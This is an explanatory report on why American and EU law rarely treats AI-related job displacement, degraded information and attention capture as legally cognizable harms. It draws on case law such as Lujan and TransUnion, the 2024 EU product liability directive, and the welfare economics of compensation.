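# AI harms the law does not recognise, and the institutions that could record them

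## What the law asks before it counts a loss as an injury

Lawyers use the term "cognizable harm" for a loss that a court will accept as the basis of a claim. Three kinds of loss that people attribute to artificial intelligence (AI) mostly fall outside that category. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the chance of one, because a machine or program now does the work. A degraded information environment is one in which the information the public shares has become less reliable, less varied or harder to find. Attention capture is design that keeps people engaged for longer than they would choose on reflection.

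These losses tend to be spread over many people or a long time, so no single share is large or easy to trace. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Noam Kolt, 2024) describes an early example from Stack Overflow, a forum for computer programmers. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, users could post huge numbers of machine-written answers that looked reliable but were often wrong. The forum could not check them one by one, so it banned them all. A programmer who wasted an afternoon on a bad answer had lost something, but hardly enough to sue over.

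A lawsuit is one way to register a harm, which means giving the loss an official category and including it in a count that someone must act on or answer for. Most other ways exist because courts turn some losses away, so this report covers the courts' tests first.

### Loss without a legal wrong

English judges settled early that losing money because of what someone else did is not enough for a claim. In 1410 two masters of the grammar school in Gloucester sued a man who had opened a rival school in the town. According to the Boston University School of Law's summary of the surviving record, the two masters had been charging 40 pence or two shillings (24 pence) a quarter for each child, but could get only 12 pence after the rival school opened. Their lawyer compared the new school to a new market that takes trade from an old one, a wrong for which the owner of the old market could already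 sue.

Justice Hankford answered that there can be damage without injury, or *damnum absque injuria*, where *damnum* means loss and *injuria* means a legal wrong. He gave the example of a mill owner who earns less because a neighbour builds a second mill. The owner has no claim unless the neighbour stops the water from reaching the owner's mill. Justice Hill added that a newcomer who was as learned as the two masters and came to teach children was doing a virtuous and charitable thing that made life easier for the people. The masters lost, and the court fined them for bringing the case.

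The case is a slightly awkward authority for the maxim, because the masters might well have lost on jurisdiction alone. Chief Justice Thirning also thought that teaching children was a spiritual matter, and that the masters' claim depended on the rights of the local prior who had appointed them, which his court had no power to try. Later judges kept the maxim anyway. Some three centuries later, in *Keeble v Hickeringhall*, a dispute over wild ducks frightened away from a decoy pond, Chief Justice Holt used the rival school as his example of a loss with no remedy. He contrasted it with a malicious act by one tradesman against another, for which the victim could sue. The size of the loss does not matter to this distinction, so a schoolmaster could sue over a few pupils lost to sabotage but not over a whole school lost to a better teacher.

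### The parts of a negligence claim

Most modern claims for accidental harm are negligence claims. Negligence is part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. A negligence claim has four parts, which Justia's *Torts Cases Outline* lists as duty, breach, causation and damages. The claimant must establish all four to win.

Suppose a van driver runs a red light and knocks down a cyclist, breaking the cyclist's leg. The driver owed the cyclist a duty, meaning an obligation to meet a certain standard of conduct to protect others, and breached it by running the light. To prove causation, the cyclist must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, as the US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. If the cyclist had instead broken the leg on ice before the van arrived, the claim for the leg would fail. The damage is the broken leg and its consequences,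 such as hospital bills and missed wages.

The but-for test works well when one driver hits one cyclist, but badly when many people each contribute a little to a loss, since each may be able to say truthfully that the loss would have happened without them.

Duty raises a different difficulty. The cyclist can recover missed wages because they follow from a bodily injury. If the police close the road after the crash and a café on it loses a day's trade, the café has suffered a pure economic loss, meaning lost money or income with no injury to the claimant's body or property. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims of this kind.

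California law generally allows no recovery in negligence for purely economic losses unless the claimant and defendant have a "special relationship", for instance where the defendant carelessly performs a transaction meant to benefit the claimant. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Gas had leaked for months from a storage facility just outside Los Angeles and, according to the claimants, severely harmed the economy of a nearby suburb. About 50,000 people sued the gas company for injury to themselves or their property, Courthouse News reported. Seven businesses, including a camera shop, a daycare center and a gas station, sued only for lost profits. The court ruled unanimously against the seven because being neighbours of the facility did not give them a special relationship with the company.

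The businesses' claims failed because the gas company owed them no duty to guard against this type of loss. Proof of cause was not the obstacle, since they could point to one company and one leak. The reasoning of 1410 does not apply to the leak, which, unlike a second school, does not benefit the public.

Judges can defend such a rule mainly on the ground that financial losses spread. A shop with no customers buys less from its suppliers, who cut their workers' hours, and the workers then spend less in other shops. Once courts compensate the first shop, it is hard to find a principled place to stop, and a moment's carelessness could bring unlimited liability. This seems a good reason in the van driver's case, but it is less persuasive for a leak that lasted months at a fixed site, where the operator could easily see who its neighbours were.

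### Who may bring a case at all

In the US federal courts a claimant must also have standing, the right to bring a case in court. Article III of the US Constitution confines federal judges to deciding "Cases" and "Controversies", and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) contains the usual statement of what that requires:

1. The claimant has suffered an "injury in fact" to a legally protected interest. The injury must be concrete, actual or imminent, and particularized, which means that it affects the claimant "in a personal and individual way".
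2. The injury is fairly traceable to the conduct that the claimant challenges, and is not the result of independent action by someone who is not before the court.
3. A decision in the claimant's favour would be likely to redress the injury.

The claimant bears the burden on all three, and by the time of trial must support them with evidence.

*Lujan* concerned endangered animals. Federal agencies had to consult the government's wildlife officials before funding projects that might threaten listed species, and in 1986 the government limited this requirement to projects in the United States or on the high seas. A conservation group sued, relying on two members. Joyce Kelly had been to Egypt and hoped to return and see the Nile crocodile. Amy Skilbred had been to Sri Lanka and hoped to go back to see the elephants and leopards. When a lawyer asked when she would go, she said that she did not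 know and that there was a civil war going on. Justice Scalia, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, accepted that courts can protect a person's interest in seeing an animal. But he wrote that the person suing must be among the injured, and that a plan to travel "some day" did not make any injury imminent.

The group also argued that it could sue because Congress had written into the Endangered Species Act that "any person" could sue over a violation. The majority held that this provision could not create standing for people with no concrete injury of their own. A federal court cannot hear a case from someone who asserts only the interest every citizen has in the proper application of the law, and whose remedy would help the public at large just as much. Many people can still sue over the same event if each suffers a concrete injury, as Scalia noted of mass frauds and mass accidents. Justice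 Blackmun, dissenting with Justice O'Connor, objected that environmental damage often hurts people far from the site, and called the ruling "a slash-and-burn expedition through the law of environmental standing".

### 8,185 people and 1,853 claims

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) makes it possible to put numbers on this. TransUnion compiles credit reports and sells them to banks, landlords and car dealers. In 2002 it began offering an extra service that compared consumers' names with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, and thousands of law-abiding Americans share a name with someone on the list. Sergio Ramirez learned he was one of them in 2011, when a Nissan salesman refused to sell him a car and his wife had to buy it in her own name.

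Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people to whom the company had sent similar letters over about seven months of that year. His main claim was that TransUnion had not used reasonable procedures to keep their files accurate, as the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires. The Act allows consumers to recover between $100 and $1,000 each for a wilful violation without proving actual loss, plus punitive damages. The jury set the statutory damages at $984.22 a person and added punitive damages of $6,353.08 each, which came to more than $60 million for the whole class. An appeal court reduced the punitive damages, bringing the total to about $40 million.

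By a majority of five to four, the Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of the 8,185 had standing to sue over the inaccurate files. These were the people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses during the seven months. The other 6,332, more than three quarters of the class, had the same false alert in their files and no claim. At the appeal court's rate of $4,921.10 a head, they accounted for about $31 million of the $40 million. (On two lesser claims, about the format of the company's letters, only Ramirez himself had standing.)

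Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, reasoned that physical and monetary harms are plainly concrete, and that an intangible harm can be too if it bears a close relationship to one that American courts have traditionally recognised. He compared being labelled a possible terrorist in front of a car dealer to defamation, which requires that the damaging statement reach someone else. He compared an alert that stays in the company's database to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. In his view, the risk that TransUnion might one day send the alert out would not support a claim for damages either, though a serious and imminent risk can justify asking a court to order a company to stop. The majority added that many of the 6,332 might first learn of their "injury" when they received a check for it.

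The harm was proved for 1,853 people, but the number who suffered it may have been a good deal higher. The two sides had agreed on whose reports were sent out in those seven months, but the claims covered 46 months. The claimants argued that many of the 6,332 had probably had reports sent out in the other 39 months, since people seldom ask for their credit file unless they are about to borrow or buy. Kavanaugh called this "a serious argument" but rejected it because the claimants had the burden of proof and had not met it.

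In the majority's view, Congress can declare a false alert an injury only up to a point. It may give legal status to harms that already exist in the world, but it may not create one by statute. Justice Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, thought that the violation of a person's legal right should be enough to count as an injury. The majority's limit binds only the federal courts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021), people without federal standing may still be able to bring their claims in a state court.

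Standing and duty are separate requirements that are easily confused. A business that loses profits because of a gas leak has a monetary harm, which is concrete enough for standing, but its claim fails because the gas company owed it no duty. The 6,332 class members had a statute that imposed a duty on TransUnion and gave them the right to sue, but they lost because they lacked a concrete harm.

### Harm to society at large

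These tests all begin with a person who has been hurt. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues that AI also causes harm that no such person can represent. She distinguishes three kinds of harm, using the example of a facial recognition system that makes more mistakes with people of colour. An individual harm thwarts the interests of an identifiable person, such as someone who suffers discrimination because of the system. A collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group. A societal harm thwarts an interest that society at large holds, beyond that sum. In her example, this is the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, which people share whether or not the system scans them.

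Under *Lujan*, a purely societal harm is close to the definition of a grievance that no one may bring. EU law also relies heavily on individuals to bring claims, and Smuha finds three obstacles there. Under the knowledge gap problem, people do not know that a system harmed them, or cannot show how, because both its workings and its use are opaque. Under the threshold problem, each person's share of the harm is too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. Under the egocentrism problem, individuals consent to a practice for personal gain, and by waiving their own protection they also undermine action by third parties on their behalf. For example, someone who agrees to share personal data may help a company or a campaign target other people who did not consent.

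American law partly solves the threshold problem by pooling small claims in class actions and awarding a fixed sum for each violation, which makes the claims worth bringing. Ramirez's lawyers used both, but *TransUnion* shows how far a concrete-harm requirement can limit this solution. Not knowing about the alerts also hurt the 6,332 class members in court, because the majority gave it as one reason for finding no injury.

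Smuha adds that societal harm often appears only after a delay and builds up as many organisations use a system repeatedly, so there may be no single cause. Her remedies, borrowed from environmental law, do not depend on an individual victim. She defines a harm, however, as a *wrongful* setback to an interest, which raises the same question that the Gloucester judges decided against the schoolmasters. A company that lawfully replaces its staff with software may set back a great many interests, but calling the result a societal harm does not show that anyone did wrong.

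### Four questions for any institution

Courts, compensation schemes, special taxes, official inquiries and regulators can all register a harm, but they differ in how they answer four questions.

1. Who is counted? A court counts the people who come forward, or whose lawyers come forward for them, and who can each prove an injury. In *TransUnion* that left out most of the people with a false alert in their files.
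2. What proof of cause is needed? In negligence, a claimant must normally show that this loss would not have happened but for this defendant's breach. Other institutions can accept weaker proof, or ask only whether a person belongs to a group that has suffered.
3. Who pays? After a successful lawsuit the defendant does. When no one can sue, the loss stays with those who suffered it, and Kolt argues that companies building AI therefore have little incentive to install adequate safeguards against diffuse harms. A public scheme can move the cost to taxpayers or to a whole industry.
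4. What action does the record trigger? A judgment for damages is an order that a court can enforce. A published finding may oblige nobody to do anything, even when it counts far more people than a court would.

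## Why claims over lost jobs, poor information and captured attention fail

Judges' written opinions give some idea of which AI harms reach American courts. Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, searched the US government's public archive of federal court opinions for those with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in the first ten pages. By April 2026 they had found 727. One of the researchers read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559, the earliest from 2006.

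To sort the opinions by subject, the researchers began with the legal scholar Ryan Calo's 2017 list of policy problems, which included the displacement of labour. They read five random batches of ten opinions, revising the categories after each batch, and dropped displacement because they did not find a significant number of cases about it. OpenAI's GPT-5 model then assigned the remaining opinions to seven categories. The researchers checked a further 50 by hand, and agreement was high (0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

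In 217 of the 559 opinions (39%), AI was only a tool in the lawsuit, for instance because someone had filed a document that a chatbot wrote. The other 342 concern intellectual property (135), consumer protection (86), data protection (43), harmful conduct such as negligence (38), discrimination and fairness (22) and competition (18). Intellectual property makes up 24% of all the opinions and 39% of those about AI itself. The paper's summary table gives 29% because it uses a base of 469 opinions. It seems to include only 127 opinions on AI as a tool in lawsuits, while the text has 217.

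The team also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, which held about 990 incidents in March 2026. Of these, 84 (8.5%) fell under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", for which the researchers found no clear counterpart among the court opinions. Only two (0.2%) fell under the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, which the researchers treat as the closest match to intellectual property, the largest group of opinions about AI itself. They do not report how many incidents involved lost jobs. A list of incidents would probably miss much job displacement anyway, because it suits events that happen on a particular day, such as a crash or a faked video, and not jobs that a company never advertises.

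These figures support the claim that displacement opinions are rare, but they do not show how many there are. Fifty opinions are a small sample from which to drop a category. If 17 of the 559 had concerned displacement, a random fifty would have missed all of them about one time in five. GPT-5 could not have identified any that the sample missed, because displacement was no longer among its options. The search also missed opinions that use only words such as "algorithm", and it did not cover state courts, where many employment disputes end up. Court opinions also provide no information about claims that the parties settled early or that no lawyer would take. The comparison with the database is even rougher, because a single researcher matched the two sets of categories.

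The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, treats all three losses as risks, with separate headings for labour market impacts, influence and manipulation, and human autonomy. But Yu and colleagues suggest that large-scale job displacement may still be far off, and that some AI products are too new for disputes over them to have reached a federal judge. A category with no cases could therefore mean that few losses have occurred or that people have no valid claim. One way to tell which is to apply the courts' tests to a claim and see where it fails.

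### Lost jobs and jobs never offered

Suppose an insurer employs forty people to answer customers' emails, buys a chatbot that can do most of the work and dismisses thirty-five of them. Their lost wages are a concrete harm and they know who dismissed them, so they have standing to sue the insurer. Their claim fails because the insurer had no obligation to keep them.

Employment in the United States is "at will" by default, which means either side may end it at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause for dismissing established employees, but its statute accepts a legitimate business reason, and replacing staff to save money is a very common business reason.

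In every exception, the employer has done some further wrong. Workers can sue if the employer broke a limit on automation in their contract or union agreement, or chose whom to dismiss by race, sex or age. If the cuts merely happen to fall hardest on older staff, the employer can defend them by showing a reasonable ground other than age. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires most employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. An employer may owe up to 60 days' pay and benefits if it fails to give notice, but otherwise owes nothing under the Act, however many jobs it cuts. The insurer's thirty-five job losses would fall below the Act's usual threshold of 50 at one site anyway.

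In Britain, the same thirty-five people could claim redundancy payments if they had two years' service. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employee is redundant when the employer needs fewer people for a particular kind of work. The payment is based on age, pay and length of service. The employee does not have to prove that the employer did anything wrong, or show whether a machine, a competitor or a recession reduced the need. The employer owes this fixed sum for a lawful act, and it is usually much smaller than the wages lost.

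The dismissed workers might instead sue the company that sold the chatbot. A negligence claim would face the same rule that barred the claims of businesses near the Los Angeles gas leak, because the workers' loss is purely economic and they have no special relationship with the seller. The nearest deliberate wrong is interference with contract, in which an outsider induces one party to a contract to drop the other. American courts generally require improper conduct, such as threats or fraud, and offering a cheaper way to do the work is ordinary competition. Chief Justice Holt made a similar distinction between a rival school and a malicious act.

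The people the insurer would have hired next year are in a worse position, because nobody can identify them. A graduate who might have applied for one of those jobs is like the conservationist who hoped to go back to Sri Lanka some day, because the injury is neither particular to the graduate nor clearly about to happen. A graduate who sued the chatbot's maker would also have trouble showing traceability, since the insurer made its own decision not to hire.

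Discrimination law protects job applicants when an employer treats some of them worse than others. In *Mobley v. Workday*, one of the cases in the sample of Yu and colleagues, a job seeker alleges that AI hiring software used by many employers screened out candidates over 40. Such a claim would not work against an employer that stops hiring altogether, because that employer treats every applicant alike.

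Some people who fear for their work sue over something else. Illustrators are suing Stability AI, which makes an image generator, for training it on their pictures without permission. Yu and colleagues counted 29 court opinions in intellectual property cases where people or companies affected by AI sued its owner. They observe that plaintiffs often challenge how a company gathered its data because the law on that is clearer than the law on what happens afterwards. If two illustrators lose the same commissions to the same software, only the one whose pictures the company copied could have a claim.

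Lost work can still matter in a copyright case. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over the use of their books to train a language model. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in 2025 that flooding the market with competing works could count against a defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission. He ruled for Meta because the authors had not offered evidence of this harm. Even on his view, competition from machines only weakens a defence to copying and is not a legal wrong in itself.

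### A worse supply of information

A false statement can support a claim when it injures a particular person. *Is the U.S. Legal System Ready for AI's Challenges to Human Values?* (Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno, 2023) mentions an Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to bribery. Defamation law requires a false statement about an identifiable target and damage to that person's reputation, and the mayor could point to all of these. Cheong et al. still thought such claims would be hard to win, because AI systems are so complex and opaque that a claimant would struggle to prove causation.

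Readers who believe a falsehood about something else are further from a remedy. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia's descriptions, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeal court ruled against them, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law and that the publisher had no duty to check the accuracy of the author's descriptions. The judges feared that such a duty would discourage publishers from sharing ideas. If people who needed liver transplants had no claim, someone who was only misinformed about vaccines or a tax deadline has little prospect of one. Courts have not settled whether the same protection covers a company whose chatbot writes the text itself.

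The US Constitution limits what legislators can do about falsehoods that harm nobody in particular. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor, the highest American military decoration. He had never served. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about military honours. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck the Act down by six votes to three. No opinion had the support of a majority, but Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the idea that falsehood alone puts speech outside the First Amendment. He wrote that earlier rulings which seemed to say so had involved defamation, fraud or "some other legally cognizable harm associated with a false statement".

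*Alvarez* concerned a criminal law, but the First Amendment also limits awards of damages, as the Court held for defamation in 1964. A statute that let any reader sue over false information in general would therefore face two constitutional objections. It would punish false statements even when they caused no harm, and most people suing under it in federal court would lack the concrete injury that the majority required in *TransUnion*.

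Even if falsehood were a wrong, a degraded information environment would be hard for any one person to sue over. If search results fill up with unreliable machine-written pages, everyone who searches is a little worse off in the same way, and *Lujan* rules out a claim based on an interest that the claimant shares with the whole public. The pages also come from thousands of producers, so removing any one of them would barely change the results. Some of the harm involves opinions rather than falsehoods. Cheong and her colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which a writing assistant built to favour certain opinions affected both what people wrote with it and what they thought afterwards. Users whose opinions change in this way may not know that anything happened.

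Occasionally a statute written for another purpose covers the harm. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in 2024, voters received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice. The League of Women Voters sued, partly under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls that use an artificial voice. The Act would not have applied if the same message had appeared on a website, although it would have been just as misleading.

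Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is a further barrier to claims against the platforms that spread material. Under it, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of terrorist attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted content connected with the attackers. The appeal court held that Section 230 barred the claims. As Yu and colleagues point out, the court never had to decide whether the algorithm had caused any harm. A case that ends this way leaves no finding on that question for others to use.

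The largest lawsuits connected with the quality of information are publishers' copyright claims, such as the *New York Times* case against OpenAI. These may help readers indirectly if the money keeps reporters employed. But the claim belongs to the owner of the articles, who may settle for a licence fee and need not spend it on reporting. Copyright also protects an article's wording but not the facts in it. If a chatbot summarises a local newspaper's reports in its own words, readers may stop visiting the paper's site and the paper may close. The paper may then have no claim, and the residents, who no longer find out what their council is doing, certainly have none.

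### Captured attention

Attention capture is the hardest of the three to describe as an injury, because the person harmed takes part willingly. Someone opens a video app meaning to spend ten minutes and closes it an hour later, because the app kept selecting videos that were hard to stop watching. Losing half an hour a day this way adds up to about 180 hours a year, or more than four working weeks.

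American law does protect people's attention from strangers. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a person who receives an unlawful automated call can recover $500 for it without showing that they lost money. Federal appeal courts have mostly accepted that unwanted calls are a concrete injury because they resemble intrusion on privacy, for which courts have long allowed claims. By this measure, courts can recognise a harm in a ten-second call but not in 180 hours spent in an app.

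Consent explains most of the difference. The caller interrupts someone who did not ask for the call, whereas the user of an app installed it, accepted its terms and can close it at any moment. Those terms often require users to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court, one of the barriers that recur in the opinions Yu and colleagues studied. The usual reply is that consent to use an app is not consent to every technique that keeps a person there. But to prove that the hour was unwanted, users would have to show what they would have chosen on reflection, and the main evidence against them would be their own daily use of the app.

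Claims are also harder to bring when the product is free. Consumer protection law, the most obvious route for a complaint about manipulative design, often compensates people for what they paid. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, allows a private person to sue only after losing "money or property". A user of a free app has lost neither, at least in the ordinary sense of those words.

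Negligence does not depend on price, but it does require a recognised type of damage, and lost time alone is not one. Families who sue social media and chatbot companies avoid this problem because they allege depression, self-harm or death. *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (Lu, 2024) gives a similar example, an algorithm intended to increase engagement that worsened addictive behaviour and mental illness in teenagers. But most users never become ill. Lu argues that harms from AI are often small and invisible but add up across millions of people, and that existing rules in the United States, the European Union and Japan either overlook some types of harm or fail to consider this cumulative effect. A class action can combine many small claims, but it does not help if the law gives each user's lost hour no value.

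### Europe's list of damage

EU legislators faced many of the same questions when they revised their rules on defective products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*.

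The Directive removes several of the obstacles that American claimants face. A manufacturer is liable without fault, so an injured person needs to prove only the defect, the damage and the link between them. Software counts as a product even if the user didn't pay for it, and this includes AI systems that run on a company's own servers. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court should presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

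But claimants can recover only for the types of damage on a closed list:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself or property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes.

Lost income is recoverable only if it results from a type of damage on the list, as when an injured person cannot work. The preamble states that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves trigger liability, so the insurer's thirty-five former employees are excluded. They would also struggle to show a defect, because a product is defective when it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and the chatbot that replaced them was safe and worked as intended.

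The European Parliament and Council took nearly the same position on information as the American judges in the mushroom case. They do not count information as a product, so their rules do not apply to the content of media files or e-books. An AI system does count as a product, so lawyers will presumably argue over where a chatbot ends and the information it supplies begins. The outcome matters to a person whom bad advice has physically injured, but not to someone who is merely less well informed, because being misinformed is not a listed harm.

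Claims over captured attention come closest to qualifying, because psychological harm counts and offering a service for free is no defence. But the harm must be medically certified, and serious enough to affect the victim's general health and possibly require treatment. This covers some teenagers with severe depression, if they can prove the rest of their case, but not a user who loses half an hour a day.

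The EU also considered a broader law. The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have helped people bring claims under each member state's ordinary fault-based rules. Unlike the product rules, it covered any type of damage and any type of victim, including businesses. But it dealt mainly with proof. It would have given claimants rebuttable presumptions, which a court accepts until the defendant disproves them, without changing the conditions of liability. Recital 10, in the text published by EU Monitor, left national law to define fault and determine which types of damage give rise to claims.

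Its effect on pure economic loss would therefore have varied by country. French law has no general rule against recovering such losses, whereas the main German provision on negligence protects a list of interests that includes health and property but not wealth as such. In both countries a dismissed worker would still have needed to show fault, and lawful automation involves none. Easier proof helps people who have a claim but lack the evidence to prove it, whereas the facts are often not in dispute when people lose work to lawful competition.

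The Commission withdrew the proposal in any case. In February 2025 it announced that it expected to do so, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It approved the withdrawal that July, and the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made it official in October.

Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn AI liability rules back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in October 2026 in which Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was already a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which the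 manufacturer has to pay. The product rules already cover her example, since the charger is defective and has damaged property. A new law on that model could make AI companies pay for more accidents, and she wants it to extend to the testing and development of AI. It would not obviously help people who lose work, reliable information or time to software that functions as its makers intended.

The table gives the nearest American claim for each kind of loss and the step at which it fails in the ordinary case.

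| Harm | Nearest claim | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement: a job lost | Wrongful dismissal | No breach: the employer may end the job for any lawful reason |
| Displacement: a job never offered | Discrimination in hiring | No unequal treatment, and no identifiable person who lost the job |
| Degraded information environment | Defamation or fraud | No particular victim: the public shares the loss |
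| Attention capture | Consumer protection or negligence | Consent, no money lost and no recognised injury |

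## The case for leaving these losses outside the law

Someone could accept that all these losses are real and still think courts are right to reject claims for them. On this view, a rule that let translators recover the income they lose to software would do more damage than the loss itself, and similar rules for information and attention would put officials in charge of what people read and how they spend their evenings. The argument about jobs is the most developed.

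### Disappointed competitors

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this case in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may interfere with a person only to prevent harm to others, but he warned that such harm does not always justify interference. Someone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's wasted effort. Society gives the losers no right, "either legal or moral", to escape this kind of suffering, because people in general do better when competitors pursue their aims undeterred by it. Mill made exceptions for fraud, treachery and force, much as Chief Justice Holt did for malicious acts.

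Mill thought trade was "a social act" that society may regulate in principle, and that restraints on producers and sellers are wrong only because they fail to achieve what their supporters want. So his argument against these restraints depends on the claim that free competition serves the general interest.

It also covers only restraints on the competitor, and a public payment to someone who lost a contest does not stop anyone else from competing. Near the end of the chapter, Mill treats government help as a separate question, on which "the reasons against interference do not turn upon the principle of liberty". He had other objections to help, including that people often manage their own affairs better than officials do and that every new task adds to the government's power.

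### Losses that pass through prices

Economists later tried to specify when competition serves the general interest. They call a side effect on other people an externality, and Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, set out the traditional distinction between two types. A technological externality affects another person or firm directly. For example, smoke from a factory dirties the sheets at a laundry, which wastes resources because the laundry has to wash them twice. A pecuniary externality affects others only through prices. A price cut moves money from sellers to buyers, and on the traditional view the gains and losses cancel out. When the Gloucester schoolmasters had to cut their fees to 12 pence, parents kept the difference.

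Suppose buyers purchase 1,000 translations at $100 each. Software then produces equally good ones for $40 each, competition lowers the price to match, and sales double to 2,000. Translators can earn $40 doing something else in the time a translation used to take.

- The translators lose $60 on each of 1,000 jobs, or $60,000.
- Buyers save $60 on each of the 1,000 translations they were already buying, also $60,000.
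- Buyers also get 1,000 extra translations. If demand follows a straight line, these are worth between $40 and $100 each to the people who buy them, or $70 on average. At a price of $40 the average gain is $30, or $30,000 in all.

Buyers therefore gain $90,000, and the net gain is $30,000, all of it from the extra translations. The net gain would be the same whether the buyers repaid the translators in full, paid them half or paid them nothing, so it cannot be used to decide who should receive compensation.

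Economists use such sums to apply the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Here the buyers could hand over $60,000 and keep $30,000. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Nicholas Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which helped people who bought bread but hurt landowners. He thought that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question on which economists, as economists, had no special authority.

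The same example shows how a right to sue could destroy the gain. Suppose courts made the software sellers pay the translators' $60,000. The sellers make no profit at $40, so they would have to raise the price. At $70 they would sell 1,500 translations and collect only $45,000 above their costs. Only a price of $100 would raise the full sum, but sales would then fall back to 1,000 and buyers would be no better off than before the software existed. The result depends on how buyers respond (if sales had tripled at $40, a price of $70 would be enough), but it is a serious objection to liability for lawful competition. If taxpayers paid the translators instead, the price could stay at $40.

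### Compensation that nobody pays

The translators gain nothing from compensation that buyers could have paid but did not. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, acknowledged this problem, writing that reformers had usually not paid compensation, so that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". He did not conclude that compensation is always due, and for inventions he thought it probably decisive that the losers should have allowed for the risk. But he warned that economists who always dismiss losers this way weaken the case for efficiency, and he wanted them to consider each reform together with some measure of compensation.

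Another weakness of the Kaldor-Hicks test is that it counts a dollar as worth the same to everyone, so $60 saved by a law firm exactly offsets $60 lost by a translator who is behind on the rent. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law also describes a logical flaw, which Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. When a change increases the supply of one good and reduces that of another, the test can approve the change and then approve reversing it. The flaw probably matters little for one small market, but AI may change many prices at once.

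These objections support sharing the gains, which governments have sometimes done through adjustment assistance, but they do little to support a lawsuit. In the example, the buyers get all the gain, and they only bought cheaper translations. The seller, who is the natural defendant, made no profit. A seller with few competitors could charge more than its costs and keep some of the gain, but this would only make it better able to pay damages.

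### Risks that nobody insures

Hicks's point about allowing for risk assumes that people have some way to do so. A homeowner can insure against fire, but translators cannot buy a policy that pays out if software halves the value of their skills. "We do not insure people on their earning abilities," wrote Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. (Lee Hsien Loong, then in the Singapore Armed Forces, later became the country's prime minister.)

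Lee and Zeckhauser used invented numbers to show why this undermines the traditional view. In their examples, two groups make different goods and then trade them. Each group must choose a production method before knowing which of two situations will arise, and nobody can buy insurance. Everyone chooses sensibly, yet in one example all of them would be better off if all had taken more risk, and in another if all had taken less. Lee and Zeckhauser suspected that people without insurance usually play too safe. If they are right, too few students may spend years learning to translate Finnish contracts, but theory alone cannot establish whether they are.

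Greenwald and Stiglitz generalised this point. When people have imperfect information and cannot insure against every risk, which is the case in "for practical purposes, all economies", the gains and losses from price changes do not cancel out. Some set of taxes and subsidies could then almost always make everyone better off. They left aside how a government would come to adopt the right ones, so a defender of the present law can reply that the improvement, though possible, may not be likely.

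This argument is a strong reply to the claim that lost jobs are merely a transfer from sellers to buyers, but it doesn't show that anyone did wrong. The inefficiency comes from the missing insurance, and the company that sells translation software is no more responsible for that than anyone else. The right remedy is public insurance or a change in taxes.

### What displaced workers lose

The $60,000 loss depends on the translators quickly finding other work that pays $40. If they found none, and could not get translation work even at the lower price, they would lose the full $100 a job, or $100,000 in total, which is more than the buyers gain. What happens to people after they lose their jobs therefore affects efficiency as well as fairness.

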